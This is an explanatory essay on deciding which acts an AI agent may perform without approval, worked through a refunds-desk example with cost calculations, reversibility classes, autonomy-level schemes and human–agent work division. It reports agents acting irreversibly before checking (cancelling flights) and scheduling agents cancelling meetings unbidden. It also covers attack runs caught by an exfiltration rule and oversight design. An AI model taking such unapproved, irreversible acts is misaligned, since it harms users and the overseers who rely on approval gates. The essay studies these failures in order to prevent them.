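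The two error rates are equally likely, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 0.997 × $39,500 − 0.5 × 0.024 × $55,000, or about $19,000, which leaves about $18,500 after the cost of the trial. Refusing without a trial would gain nothing. The trial would recover its cost even if only about 260 refunds followed it. A pass mark of three errors would be worth about $140 more, because an agent that makes exactly four errors is slightly more likely to be the bad one.

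If the $500 pays only for clerks' time, each review costs $5, the same amount that a correct refund saves. Reviewing every refund permanently would therefore gain the company nothing, and the trial is worthwhile because the company can stop reviewing every refund when it ends.

A trial is useful only if its result could change the decision, and that depends on the cost of an error. If a wrong refund cost only $10, even the bad agent would earn the company an average of $3.50 per act, so it could start work without a trial. If a wrong act cost $10,000, as closing a major customer's account might, even the good agent would lose an average of about $95 per act, and no trial result could justify letting it work unsupervised.

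The $19,000 also depends on the clerk catching every error in the trial. If the clerk catches only half, the bad agent appears to make about five errors in 100 and passes 44% of the time. The expected gain before the cost of the trial falls to about $7,800, and some wrong refunds reach customers during the trial. Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. They recommend periodically planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them.

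Real error rates can also take more than two values. An agent that gets 6% of refunds wrong costs the company an average of $1.30 per refund and has about a 28% chance of passing this trial. The company would need a longer trial to reliably distinguish such an agent from one that is just good enough, with an error rate below about 4.8%.

### The case for permitting more, sooner

One argument for giving permission earlier is that, in the example, every refund a good agent isn't allowed to handle costs the company $3.95. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes a broader claim, based on how people use Anthropic's models. It describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice.

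Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that experienced users may have been trusting the agent with more. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session.

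The turn lengths are weak evidence of an overhang. Only about one turn in a thousand is longer than the 99.9th percentile, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds and nearly every percentile below the 99th was relatively stable. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and their projects changed. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

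A larger problem is that turn length measures how long people let an agent run, not how much it can safely handle. An agent can work for 45 minutes and still produce the wrong answer. The staff figures are closer to a measure of competence, but Claude itself judged which tasks succeeded. Fewer interventions could also mean people were checking less.

Anthropic also cites Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of nearly five hours on METR's tests. It acknowledges that this figure is not directly comparable with the turn lengths it reports, partly because the tests have no real consequences.

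The coding data may not carry over to other work either. Anthropic notes that people can test and review software before releasing it, and that trust may grow more slowly where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The overhang could still be real, but finding out whether it exists for refunds requires a trial on refunds, not data on how long programmers let a coding agent run.

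### The case against full autonomy

Some critics object to full autonomy even for an agent with a good record. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that people should always keep some control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also argues that people should keep some control.

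"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" sorts agents into five levels by how much the model controls what a program does. At the first level, the program only processes the model's output. At the second, the model chooses between fixed paths. At the third, it selects a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code. The refunds agent is at the fourth level because the company decides which tools exist and the model decides how to use them, so the proposed ban on fifth-level agents would not cover it.

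Their argument starts from faults in the underlying models, which can give false or inconsistent answers. A false answer in a simple program may only mislead a reader, but in an agent it can lead to the wrong tool call, and over many steps one error can cause others. Below the top level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code may create security breaches that nobody foresaw, and 100 clean trial results reveal little about code it has not yet written.

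Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems. The case is good evidence for an independent human check on catastrophic decisions, but much weaker evidence for one on a $50 refund, where checking can cost more than the errors it prevents.

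Mitchell and colleagues consider the opposing view that full autonomy could advance the study of human intelligence or compensate for human error. Supporters of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities, also hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system if anyone builds it. This does not settle how much of the benefit would remain under that control, which is what the two sides disagree about.

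Another objection is that Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and reasoned about how each risk changes with autonomy, but did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They also find that some benefits, such as efficiency, can grow with autonomy, so showing that risk rises is not enough to show that the added risks outweigh the added benefits.

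The scope of the ban is uncertain too. The paper's table puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding agents. Its written definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", which could exempt a coding agent confined to a sealed test environment. The narrower version is easier to defend because it would ban agents that could escape their limits but still allow agents that write code within them.

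Anthropic agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that people must be able to intervene. It opposes rules that require approval of every action and would focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. This approach works for a long coding task, which a programmer can stop halfway and inspect, but it offers little protection when the agent closes an account or sends a payment, because the act may be complete before a clerk has seen it.

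## Which acts should an unproven agent be allowed to perform?

To start an agent on acts where mistakes do little harm, a company has to judge how much harm a mistake in each act would do and compare it with what the agent saves. The refunds company might let its agent draft replies unsupervised, have a clerk check each refund before payment, and keep account closures for people.

### What makes a mistake serious

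The most obvious property is the size of the loss if the agent makes a mistake. On the refunds desk, a poor draft wastes a minute of a clerk's time, while a wrongly closed account can lose the company thousands of dollars in business.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which covers AI models that build, defend and test software, calls reversibility the most important criterion for automating an act, because a mistake that can be undone does no harm beyond the work of repairing it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that in a task with several steps, an early irreversible act can limit every later correction.

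An act may look reversible when it isn't. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly: there is a full record of that state, the agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a wrong email to a customer from the sent folder fails the last requirement, because the customer may already have read it.

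Waghmare and Sufi sort acts into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The table adds examples from the refunds desk.

| Class | Possible recovery | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed | Act alone | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | Exact | Act, then notify | Edit an internal note whose earlier version the system keeps |
| R2, compensable | Close enough, at a limited and known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Grant store credit that the company can cancel |
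| R3, hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Suspend a customer's access |
| R4, irreversible | None | Never act alone | Send one customer's address to another |

Even a compensable act can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, so the classes don't measure severity. Undoing a mistake can also destroy good work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a whole file erased every later edit by someone else. Merging the versions preserved a later edit to a different paragraph, but when both edits changed the same line, merging left the file unchanged. On the refunds desk, restoring this morning's copy of a customer record could delete the new address that a clerk entered at noon.

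The harm also depends on how quickly somebody notices the mistake. Suppose the agent misreads a rule and sends 40 wrong refunds a day, each for $50. The company loses $2,000 if a clerk notices after a day, but $60,000 if the error first shows up in the accounts after 30 days. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that when there is too little time to check an act beforehand, the company must either let the agent act without approval or not automate the act. For example, a parcel might leave in two minutes when a clerk needs five to check a request to stop it.

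Acts that affect outsiders need more caution than those whose effects stay inside the company. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an agent's acts partly by whether their effects reach another party and whether they give someone lasting access. Adding a stranger's email address to a customer's account moves no money, but it may let the stranger request refunds for months.

Small effects can also add up. A $50 limit on each refund doesn't stop an agent from sending 1,000 of them. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, would score each tool call from 0 to 1 for irreversibility and require a person to reauthorise the agent once the running total reached a set limit. Because a single total lumps very different harms together, the refunds desk might do better with separate daily caps on money paid out and emails sent.

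### Why permission belongs to an act in a setting

The same act can be safe in one setting and harmful in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. In their set-ups, Chromium and Firefox restored text typed into a plain box but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text typed into a richer editor. A general permission to close tabs would therefore cover some closures that are harmless and others that destroy somebody's work.

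Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about whole agents in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft. They make claims of reliability about a deployment, which includes the model, tools, credentials and working environment, because the same product poses different risks in a sealed test and in live systems. They also sort acts into 12 classes, from reading data to creating other agents. Judged by its acts alone, an agent that reads records without supervision poses less risk than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, although access to sensitive data can raise the first agent's risk considerably.

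A permission that names only a tool is usually too vague. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) describes an act by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. An instruction to "notify the customer", for example, could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. The refunds company could let its agent return up to $50 to the card used for an order, but require a clerk's approval for sending the same amount to a new bank account. Both acts use the refund tool, but a thief could benefit much more from the second.

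Finer distinctions between acts take more work to maintain. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that a coarse classification blocks safe acts, while a very fine one becomes a burden. The refunds desk could start with a dozen kinds of act and split a kind only when its cases need different treatment.

### What autonomy levels measure

Several schemes summarise an agent's independence as a numbered level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* bases the number on the user's role. Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) base their Allowed Autonomy Level on how much independence an organisation is prepared to answer for. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, September 2026), a method for planning agent deployments, uses Risk-Aligned Independence Levels (RAIL) to summarise what an organisation has authorised.

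| Level | User's role | Allowed Autonomy Level | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Agent finds and summarises information |
| 1 | Operator | "Hands on": a person calls the agent for each task | Agent recommends; a person decides and acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | "Instructions on": the agent only advises | A person approves each consequential act |
| 3 | Consultant | "Eyes on": a person supervises the agent's acts | Agent performs a defined class of acts without individual approval |
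| 4 | Approver | "Mind on": people set goals and limits | Agent coordinates broader tasks under supervision |
| 5 | Observer | "Mind off": people set policies | – |

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a clerk acting as an operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator divides the claims with the agent and can take over its share. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, and may have no direct way to take control. An approver deals only with obstacles the agent can't resolve, such as a missing password or an act that needs a signature. An observer can only read the logs or switch the agent off.

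This scheme measures the user's involvement well but leaves out the harm the agent could do. An agent that can only use a calculator may rank high because it runs unattended, while one with access to every customer's money may rank lower because it asks before each step. Zheng and colleagues make the related criticism that the scheme has no procedure for assessing an agent's capability or the consequences of giving it a particular level.

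One procedure starts with the agent's capability, which sets the highest level it may have. An agent that can complete tasks defined by people but can't plan open-ended work may go no higher than level 3. Reviewers then consider the risk and can choose a lower level. If the risk is unacceptable even at level 1, the organisation has to redesign the application before deploying it.

The procedure depends on judging whether the risk is acceptable, which ExxonMobil does with its existing risk questionnaire. The levels themselves give little help to a company without one. Level 3 is broad, covering acts that a person approves, acts that the company can reverse, and unapproved acts with some other protection. A higher level also doesn't always permit more, since a clerk can call the agent to carry out a single task at level 1, but the agent only gives advice at level 2.

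RAIL avoids some of these problems by classifying each act separately. In Cuneo and colleagues' example of a fictional bank, an assistant may retrieve account information freely, but the client must approve every payment. The binding document, which they call the operating envelope, lists the permitted acts, accounts, tools, limits and conditions for stopping. Reviewers must also consider the order of acts and the total exposure they create. RAIL does not measure capability or risk, and Cuneo and colleagues deliberately provide no formula for turning a risk score into a level. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

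The same level number means different things in different schemes. An agent that processes claims on its own but waits for a clerk's approval before each payment would be at level 4 by the user's role, level 3 by Allowed Autonomy Level and level 2 by RAIL. A contract that permits "level 3 autonomy" without naming the scheme could therefore allow unapproved payments that one side meant to forbid.

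### How sure must the company be?

Armesto and Kolb offer a definition that takes severity into account. Their "delegation envelope", proposed in April 2026, is the set of acts an agent may perform without asking. An act belongs in the envelope if

Pr(the act meets all four conditions) ≥ α(R),

where R is the act's severity and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. The probability takes account of everything that has happened in the task so far.

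The four conditions concern meaning, evidence, method and authority. For a refund, the agent must understand which order the customer means, rely on current records and policy, follow the approved procedure, and stay within its $50 limit. If each condition had a 98% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). That might be enough for a $50 refund but not for closing an account.

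Armesto and Kolb apply the idea to an agent that rebooks business travel. The agent may hold a fare on its own for a domestic trip in the same cabin if the price rises by no more than $200. It must pass international trips and larger increases to a person, and it asks when a case is close to a limit. It may not buy a ticket without approval.

Under this definition, the company chooses the threshold and estimates the probability. A model's own confidence would be a poor basis for that estimate unless tests had shown that it matches how often the model is right. The framework is conceptual and has not been tested in a trial. An act can also satisfy all four conditions under a bad policy.

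### When to allow, review or withhold an act

A simple calculation can supply the missing threshold. Let *B* be what the company saves when the agent performs an act correctly instead of leaving it to a person, and *L* what it loses when the agent gets the act wrong. Let *q* be the error rate, *c* the cost of reviewing one act, and *d* the catch rate, the share of wrong acts that the reviewer stops. The average value of an act is then:

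- (1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* if the agent acts alone
- (1 − *q*)*B* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c* if a person reviews the act first
- zero if the company leaves the act to people

Review lets through fewer errors but costs *c* every time. The company should choose the option with the highest value.

Suppose the error rate is 5%, roughly the upper bound after 60 error-free trials. A correct act saves $5, and a quick check by the clerk costs $2 and catches 90% of errors. For simplicity, acts differ only in the loss an error causes, and a wrong refund loses only the $50 paid out.

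| Act | Loss from an error | Agent alone | With review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a reply | $1 | $4.70 | $2.75 | Allow |
| Issue a refund | $50 | $2.25 | $2.50 | Allow with review |
| Close an account | $5,000 | −$245.25 | −$22.25 | Withhold |

Review is better than letting the agent act alone when *qdL* is greater than *c*, which here means a loss above about $44. Above $550, even a reviewed act loses money on average, so the company should leave it to people.

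If an act that meets all four conditions counts as correct, the calculation also gives a threshold for the delegation envelope. Letting the agent act alone is better than withholding the act when the probability of a correct act exceeds *L*/(*B* + *L*), which is about 17% for a draft, 91% for a refund and 99.9% for an account closure. An agent that is right 95% of the time meets the threshold for refunds but not for closures. For refunds, review is still slightly better than letting the agent act alone.

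Whether refunds are worth reviewing depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If clerks catch only 13.6% of errors, a rate from research on human approval, each review prevents an average loss of 34 cents but costs $2. The value of a reviewed refund then falls to $0.59, compared with $2.25 when the agent acts alone. Review is worth its cost on a $50 refund only if clerks catch at least 80% of errors.

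With these costs, review is never the best choice if the catch rate is below about 42%, however large the loss. The company should then let the agent act alone when an error costs less than $95. When an error costs more, the company should withhold the act, because such a weak reviewer wouldn't make it safe enough to permit.

After 300 error-free trials, the company could assume an error rate of 1%. The refund would then be worth $4.45 without review and $2.90 with it, so the agent could send refunds on its own. An account closure would still lose the company $2.05 on average, even with review.

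Changing the act may help more than running more trials. The company could replace closures with suspensions that a clerk can lift as soon as a customer complains. If a wrong suspension cost $40, the rule would let even the agent with a 5% error rate suspend accounts alone. Waghmare and Sufi's policy would still require a person to approve each suspension, because it puts all changes to access in the R3 class regardless of their cost.

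The rule also overstates how well people perform, because valuing withheld acts at zero assumes that clerks make no costly mistakes. If clerks close the wrong account more than about once in 200 closures, the reviewed agent becomes the cheaper choice, so the company should measure its clerks' errors before using the rule to exclude the agent. The value calculated for the reviewed agent is also too high if clerks reject some correct acts, because the company then loses the savings from those acts.

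### Losses that are hard to price

The company may know what a wrong refund costs but can only guess at the cost of losing a customer. Rough estimates are good enough when they are far from a boundary. Even if the estimated $5,000 loss from a wrong closure were nine times too high, the company should still withhold that act from the agent. The decision about refunds is more sensitive to errors in the estimate, because the $50 loss is close to the $44 boundary, but a wrong choice there costs only about 25 cents per refund.

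Other losses don't belong in the calculation. Sending a customer's new address to a violent former partner could endanger the customer, and no number of $5 savings would justify that risk. Cuneo and colleagues insist that savings cannot override legal duties, and Hsu and colleagues would refuse to certify an agent that fails a critical safety test, however good its average performance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes a workable order for such decisions, in which software first blocks forbidden acts, then allows low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. Once the company has decided which acts to forbid, it can use the rule to sort the rest.

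### Harmless permissions that combine badly

People who judge acts one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. An agent might be allowed to update customers' bank details, which a clerk can correct, and to send refunds of up to $50. With both permissions, it could send a customer's refund to a stranger. It could also get around the limit by splitting a $2,000 refund into 40 payments.

Armesto and Kolb set conditions on sequences of acts as well as on each act. For example, a company may let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. Such combinations are harder to spot when several agents share the work. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent that retrieves data, another that prepares a transaction and a third that submits it. Together they complete an act that none of them could perform alone.

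Waghmare and Sufi tested a partial remedy on recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent had read any data, their software treated sending information out as irreversible unless the company had approved the destination. The software would have paused the harmful act in all 29 attacks that they could link to a particular act. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have paused 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule raised the number of approval requests only from 1,895 to 1,904. But it would have paused the other 11 attacks only because it treated visits to web pages as possible leaks, and we can't tell from replayed runs what an agent would have tried next after a refusal.

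### Can an agent tell which acts matter?

A company could avoid much of this sorting by telling the agent to ask before doing anything consequential, but the agent may not reliably recognise such acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists this as an unsolved problem.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between judging an act and performing one properly. When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to decide whether to allow, block or defer a proposed act, they were right in 94% to 98% of cases. When they had to gather the evidence and carry out a single act themselves, they succeeded in only 47% to 60%. Under the strict scoring, a correct refund for a duplicate charge counted as a failure if the agent had not first established that the charge was a duplicate. The two tests used different cases, so the gap is not an exact measure of lost ability, but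 it suggests that an agent's good answers about what it should do are weak evidence that it will check before acting.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested restraint more directly, with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version of a task in which the agent should act and another that contains a reason to stop or ask. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, compared with at most 25% for choosing at random. Some agents noticed the problem only after doing something irreversible. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled first and then found no suitable seat. Newer models may do better, but restraint in the tests was largely independent of skill at completing tasks, so a company can't assume that a more capable agent will know when to stop.

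These results favour sorting acts in advance instead of relying on the agent's judgement. People find the sorting difficult too. When Sufi reviewed a sample of the tool classifications with AI assistance, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft. He put 67 tools in a higher class and six in a lower one, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could undo it. Any company's list will therefore probably contain some mistakes, and it won't include new tools. Waghmare and Sufi's software puts every act it doesn't recognise in the irreversible class, so the agent asks for approval, sometimes unnecessarily, instead of acting without it.

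## How should acts be divided when people and agents hold overlapping roles?

Once the company has decided that its agent may issue refunds, it still has to decide who handles each claim, because the clerks can issue refunds too. Researchers who study how people work with machines call this division of work function allocation. The law reserves some acts for people. For the rest, the company can draw on research that began with air traffic control in 1951.

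### From a list of strengths to stages of a task

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report that listed 11 abilities and whether people or machines were better at each. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the list. Fitts's group thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from examples and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list means that each task should go to whichever does it better.

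Some entries are out of date, since language models now recognise patterns and recall facts. Fitts's group had warned that nobody could foresee what machines people would build. De Winter and Dodou defend the list because it captures the main regularity of automation, that people automate what machines do better. But they treat it as a theory that explains such choices, not as a method for making them. The refunds company needs a method, and it can't divide the work by comparing strengths while nobody knows whether the agent or the clerk is better at a given kind of claim.

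Critics also object to what they call the substitution myth. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), which applies older automation research to AI-assisted design, describes the myth as the assumption that a machine can take over a person's tasks without fundamentally changing the rest of the system. If the agent takes the easy refunds, the clerks spend the day on disputes and suspected fraud, and they also have to monitor the agent.

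In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) start from the premise that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Their model divides a task into four stages and lets the designer choose a different degree of automation for each.

| Stage | On the refunds desk | Possible division |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Find the order, the payment and earlier claims | Agent |
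| Analysing it | Compare the claim with the returns policy | Agent, with the records open to the clerk |
| Deciding | Grant or refuse the refund | Clerk |
| Acting | Send the payment | Agent, after the clerk decides |

Deciding about each stage separately is more useful than asking whether to automate refunds, because the company can give the agent the searching and typing while a clerk still approves or refuses each refund. But the stages depend on each other. If the agent retrieves the wrong order, even a careful clerk will judge the wrong order, so the clerk needs to see the original records as well as the agent's summary.

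The model's primary criteria for a design are its effects on people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes are secondary. That ranking suits a well-understood machine better than an unproven agent, whose reliability is the main thing in doubt.

### When one party acts and another answers for it

Dividing work among several parties adds the work of coordinating them. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) distinguishes taskwork, which the job needs however it is divided, from teamwork, which a particular division creates. Each party must be able to perform each of its functions, and to handle all of them together along with the teamwork. A clerk may be good at phone calls, fraud cases and checking refunds but still be unable to check 200 refunds a day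 while answering the phone. Feigh and Pritchett note that some problems show up only in detailed simulation or live operation. The company should therefore test the agent alone and also rehearse a busy day with the clerks and the agent working together.

The need for teamwork grows when one party acts and another answers for the result. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, call this an authority-responsibility mismatch. The responsible party has to find out what happened, watch the party that acts, and sometimes step in. Suppose clerks used to spend five minutes on each of 200 refunds a day, or about 17 hours in total, and the agent now handles them. If the clerk who answers for those refunds spends two minutes reading each one, monitoring takes nearly seven hours a day, which a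 plan that records only who sends the refunds will leave out.

Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, with 25 combinations of who performed each action and who was responsible for it. The total load on the pilots and the air traffic controller depended more on who was responsible than on who acted. The work itself required air and ground to exchange the most information when they shared it about equally, because each side then needed details the other had set. For the refunds desk, this is a reason to give each claim entirely to one party where possible, and to pass a claim back and forth only when a clerk's decision is worth the extra coordination.

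The simulated pilots and controller made no errors, and the software added a monitoring task for every mismatch. The study therefore estimates how much monitoring a design requires, but it can't show whether people would do it. A clerk responsible for 200 refunds might check only 20, so the mismatch would leave 180 unchecked instead of adding the work of checking them.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind raise the related problem in *Intelligent AI Delegation* of how many agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Organisations now need a number for this, similar to the "span of control" that managers use for how many workers one person can manage effectively. The number will vary with the task, so a clerk who can oversee five agents that draft replies may manage only one that sends money.

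One remedy is to keep responsibility close to the power to act. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends naming the person responsible for each decision about an agent, including the person who grants its authority and the one who supervises its consequential acts. Responsibility and power can't match perfectly, because an agent can act but can't be held accountable. But the clerk could answer only for the refunds he or she approves, and the manager who let the agent send small refunds on its own could answer for those.

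### How shared roles fail

Even a competent agent and a competent clerk can produce bad results together. Suppose a customer emails about a broken kettle and then phones. The agent handles the email, a clerk takes the call, and each sends a $50 refund. Both decisions were right given the information available, but the company has paid twice. To prevent duplicate acts, the agent and clerk need to share one record per claim, and either must reserve that record before working on the claim. The payment system should also reject a second refund for the same item. Reservations need to expire, or a crashed agent could lock a claim for good.

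Acts that each party leaves to the other are harder to notice, because nothing happens. The agent might mark a claim as suspected fraud and stop. A clerk who sees the note may assume that the agent has refused the claim, and the customer never gets an answer. *Models for responsibility assignment* proposes mapping who is responsible for what across a whole system of people and machines, to find duties that nobody has, duties that the wrong party has, and parties with too many duties. Such a map can show gaps in the plan, but not individual claims that get dropped in daily work. To catch those, the desk can keep whoever passes on a claim responsible for it until the other party accepts it, and show a supervisor every transfer that nobody has accepted within an hour.

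An agent with several colleagues may also receive conflicting instructions. A clerk might tell it to refund all the recalled kettles immediately, while a manager tells it to wait for the supplier. If the agent follows the latest message, the outcome depends on who typed last. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may be reluctant to challenge a request, because models tend to follow instructions and agree with people. They want agents to question requests that break no rule but are unclear in context. The refunds company shouldn't rely only on the agent to do this. It can rank the sources of instructions, with written policy first, then the manager, the clerks and the customer. When two clerks of equal rank disagree, the software should hold the claim for a named supervisor.

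Sometimes the quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use a clerk's login. The agent then has the clerk's $2,000 limit instead of its own $50 one. The payment log shows the clerk's name beside refunds she never saw, and the company can't shut the agent out without shutting her out too. The company can fix this by giving the agent its own account and limit, and by logging both the agent and the person who asked for each act.

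The last failure occurs when one party both proposes and approves an act. Companies prevent this through separation of duties, which requires at least two people to complete a sensitive transaction so that neither can commit fraud or make a serious mistake alone. A clerk could get around this rule by asking an agent to prepare a refund for a friend and then approving it. The log would show a preparer and an approver, even though the clerk controlled both steps. The payment system should therefore record who requested the refund and refuse approval from that person.

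A second copy of the agent makes a poor approver because it can make the same mistake as the first. If the first copy gets 5% of refunds wrong, an independent checker who misses one error in ten would cut the error rate to 0.5%, but a copy that misreads the same rule would leave it at 5%. The approver should be a person who didn't request the refund, although a person can also be a weak check.

### Sending each claim to the party likelier to be right

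These remedies keep the clerks and the agent from interfering with each other, but they don't determine who should get which claim. Learning to defer is a machine-learning method for making that choice. Developers train a model on past cases for which they have the machine's answer, the person's answer and the correct one. For each new case, the model estimates how likely the machine and the person are to be wrong and sends the case to the one less likely to err.

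Whether a person or an agent performs an act should depend on how well each is likely to do it. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes some older systems that handed a decision to a person whenever the machine's uncertainty was high. That rule sends a hard claim to the clerk even if the clerk is likely to do worse than the agent.

Suppose the agent gets 5% of routine claims and 20% of unusual ones wrong, while a clerk gets 8% and 10% wrong. Four claims in five are routine.

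| Who handles the claims | Error rate, routine | Error rate, unusual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| Clerk alone | 8% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Agent on routine, clerk on unusual | 5% | 10% | 6% |

The split has an overall error rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%, or 6%. In 10,000 claims, that is 200 fewer errors than the agent would make alone. This gain is not visible in the overall error rates of 8% for the agent and 8.4% for the clerk, which make the two look almost interchangeable.

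Sending unusual claims to a clerk reduces errors but doesn't always save money. If the clerk's time costs $5 per claim and the chance of an error falls by ten percentage points, this is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $50. The split also depends on recognising unusual claims reliably. If the software mistakes three in ten of them for routine ones, the overall error rate rises to 6.6%.

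A larger difficulty is that the company has to set the split without knowing the agent's error rates. The next table keeps the clerk's rates the same and varies the agent's.

| Agent's true error rates (routine, unusual) | Agent alone | Clerk alone | Split | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 20% | 8% | 8.4% | 6% | Split |
| 5%, 5% | 5% | 8.4% | 6% | Agent alone |
| 12%, 20% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 11.6% | Clerk alone |

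The same split is the best choice in the first case but worse than using clerks alone in the third. The company can't determine which case it is in from an average score, because it needs a rate for each party on each kind of claim.

Ordinary testing provides those rates slowly, because a random sample of 300 claims contains only about 60 unusual ones. If the agent gets 12 of those wrong and the clerks get 6 wrong in a similar sample, the difference could still be due to chance. The company could instead collect unusual claims and have the agent prepare an answer to each one while a clerk decides the claim without seeing the agent's answer. The company would then have both answers to each claim, which learning to defer also requires. If the agent were updated, its earlier results might no longer apply.

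### Handing a decision back to a busy person

Even a good division of acts fails if the clerk doesn't respond. The Electric Elves, an early office experiment that ran at the University of Southern California from June to December 2000, had this problem. About a dozen software agents each served one member of a research group. They rescheduled meetings when somebody was late, found speakers and ordered lunch. In *Electric Elves* (2008), Tambe, Bowring and colleagues recall that the project set out to study how agents coordinate with one another, and that the question of how much each agent should decide for itself arose unexpectedly.

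Each agent first learned rules from its user's past choices. One set predicted what the user would want, and another determined when to ask. If the rules called for asking, the agent waited until the user replied, however long that took, while colleagues sat in a meeting room, not knowing whether the user would come. The researchers then had the agent decide for itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes.

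Scerri and colleagues list some embarrassing failures among the results. One agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from past examples, and it also volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another user's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its time limit ran out. An agent also delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

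When the time limit expired, agents made decisions that their own rules had just marked for a person. The refunds desk could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the clerks answer only half of the unusual claims in time, and the agent decides the rest. The error rate on unusual claims then rises from 10% to 15%, and the overall rate rises to 7%, so the desk loses half of what it gained from the split.

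Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence called a transfer-of-control strategy. The agent may ask a person to decide, take the decision back, ask somebody else, or gain time by changing the arrangements, for example by delaying a meeting by 15 minutes. For each moment at which a person or agent might decide, they subtract the harm done by waiting until then from the quality of that decision. The strategy's expected value is the average of these results, weighted by how likely each one is.

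Suppose that on the refunds desk, after allowing for mistakes, a clerk's decision on an unusual claim is worth $10 to the company and the agent's is worth $2. A clerk has a 50% chance of answering within an hour and a 90% chance of answering within a day. Waiting an hour costs $0.50 in goodwill. Waiting a day costs $3, or $1 if the agent first tells the customer to expect a delay. For simplicity, the full waiting cost applies every time.

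| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Agent decides at once | $2.00 |
| Ask a clerk; agent decides after an hour | $5.50 |
| Ask a clerk; agent decides after a day | $6.20 |
| Tell the customer, ask a clerk; agent decides after a day | $8.20 |

A short message to the customer helps more than a stricter time limit. For a claim that could do serious harm, the sequence should end with the claim still unpaid and a supervisor informed, not with the agent guessing.

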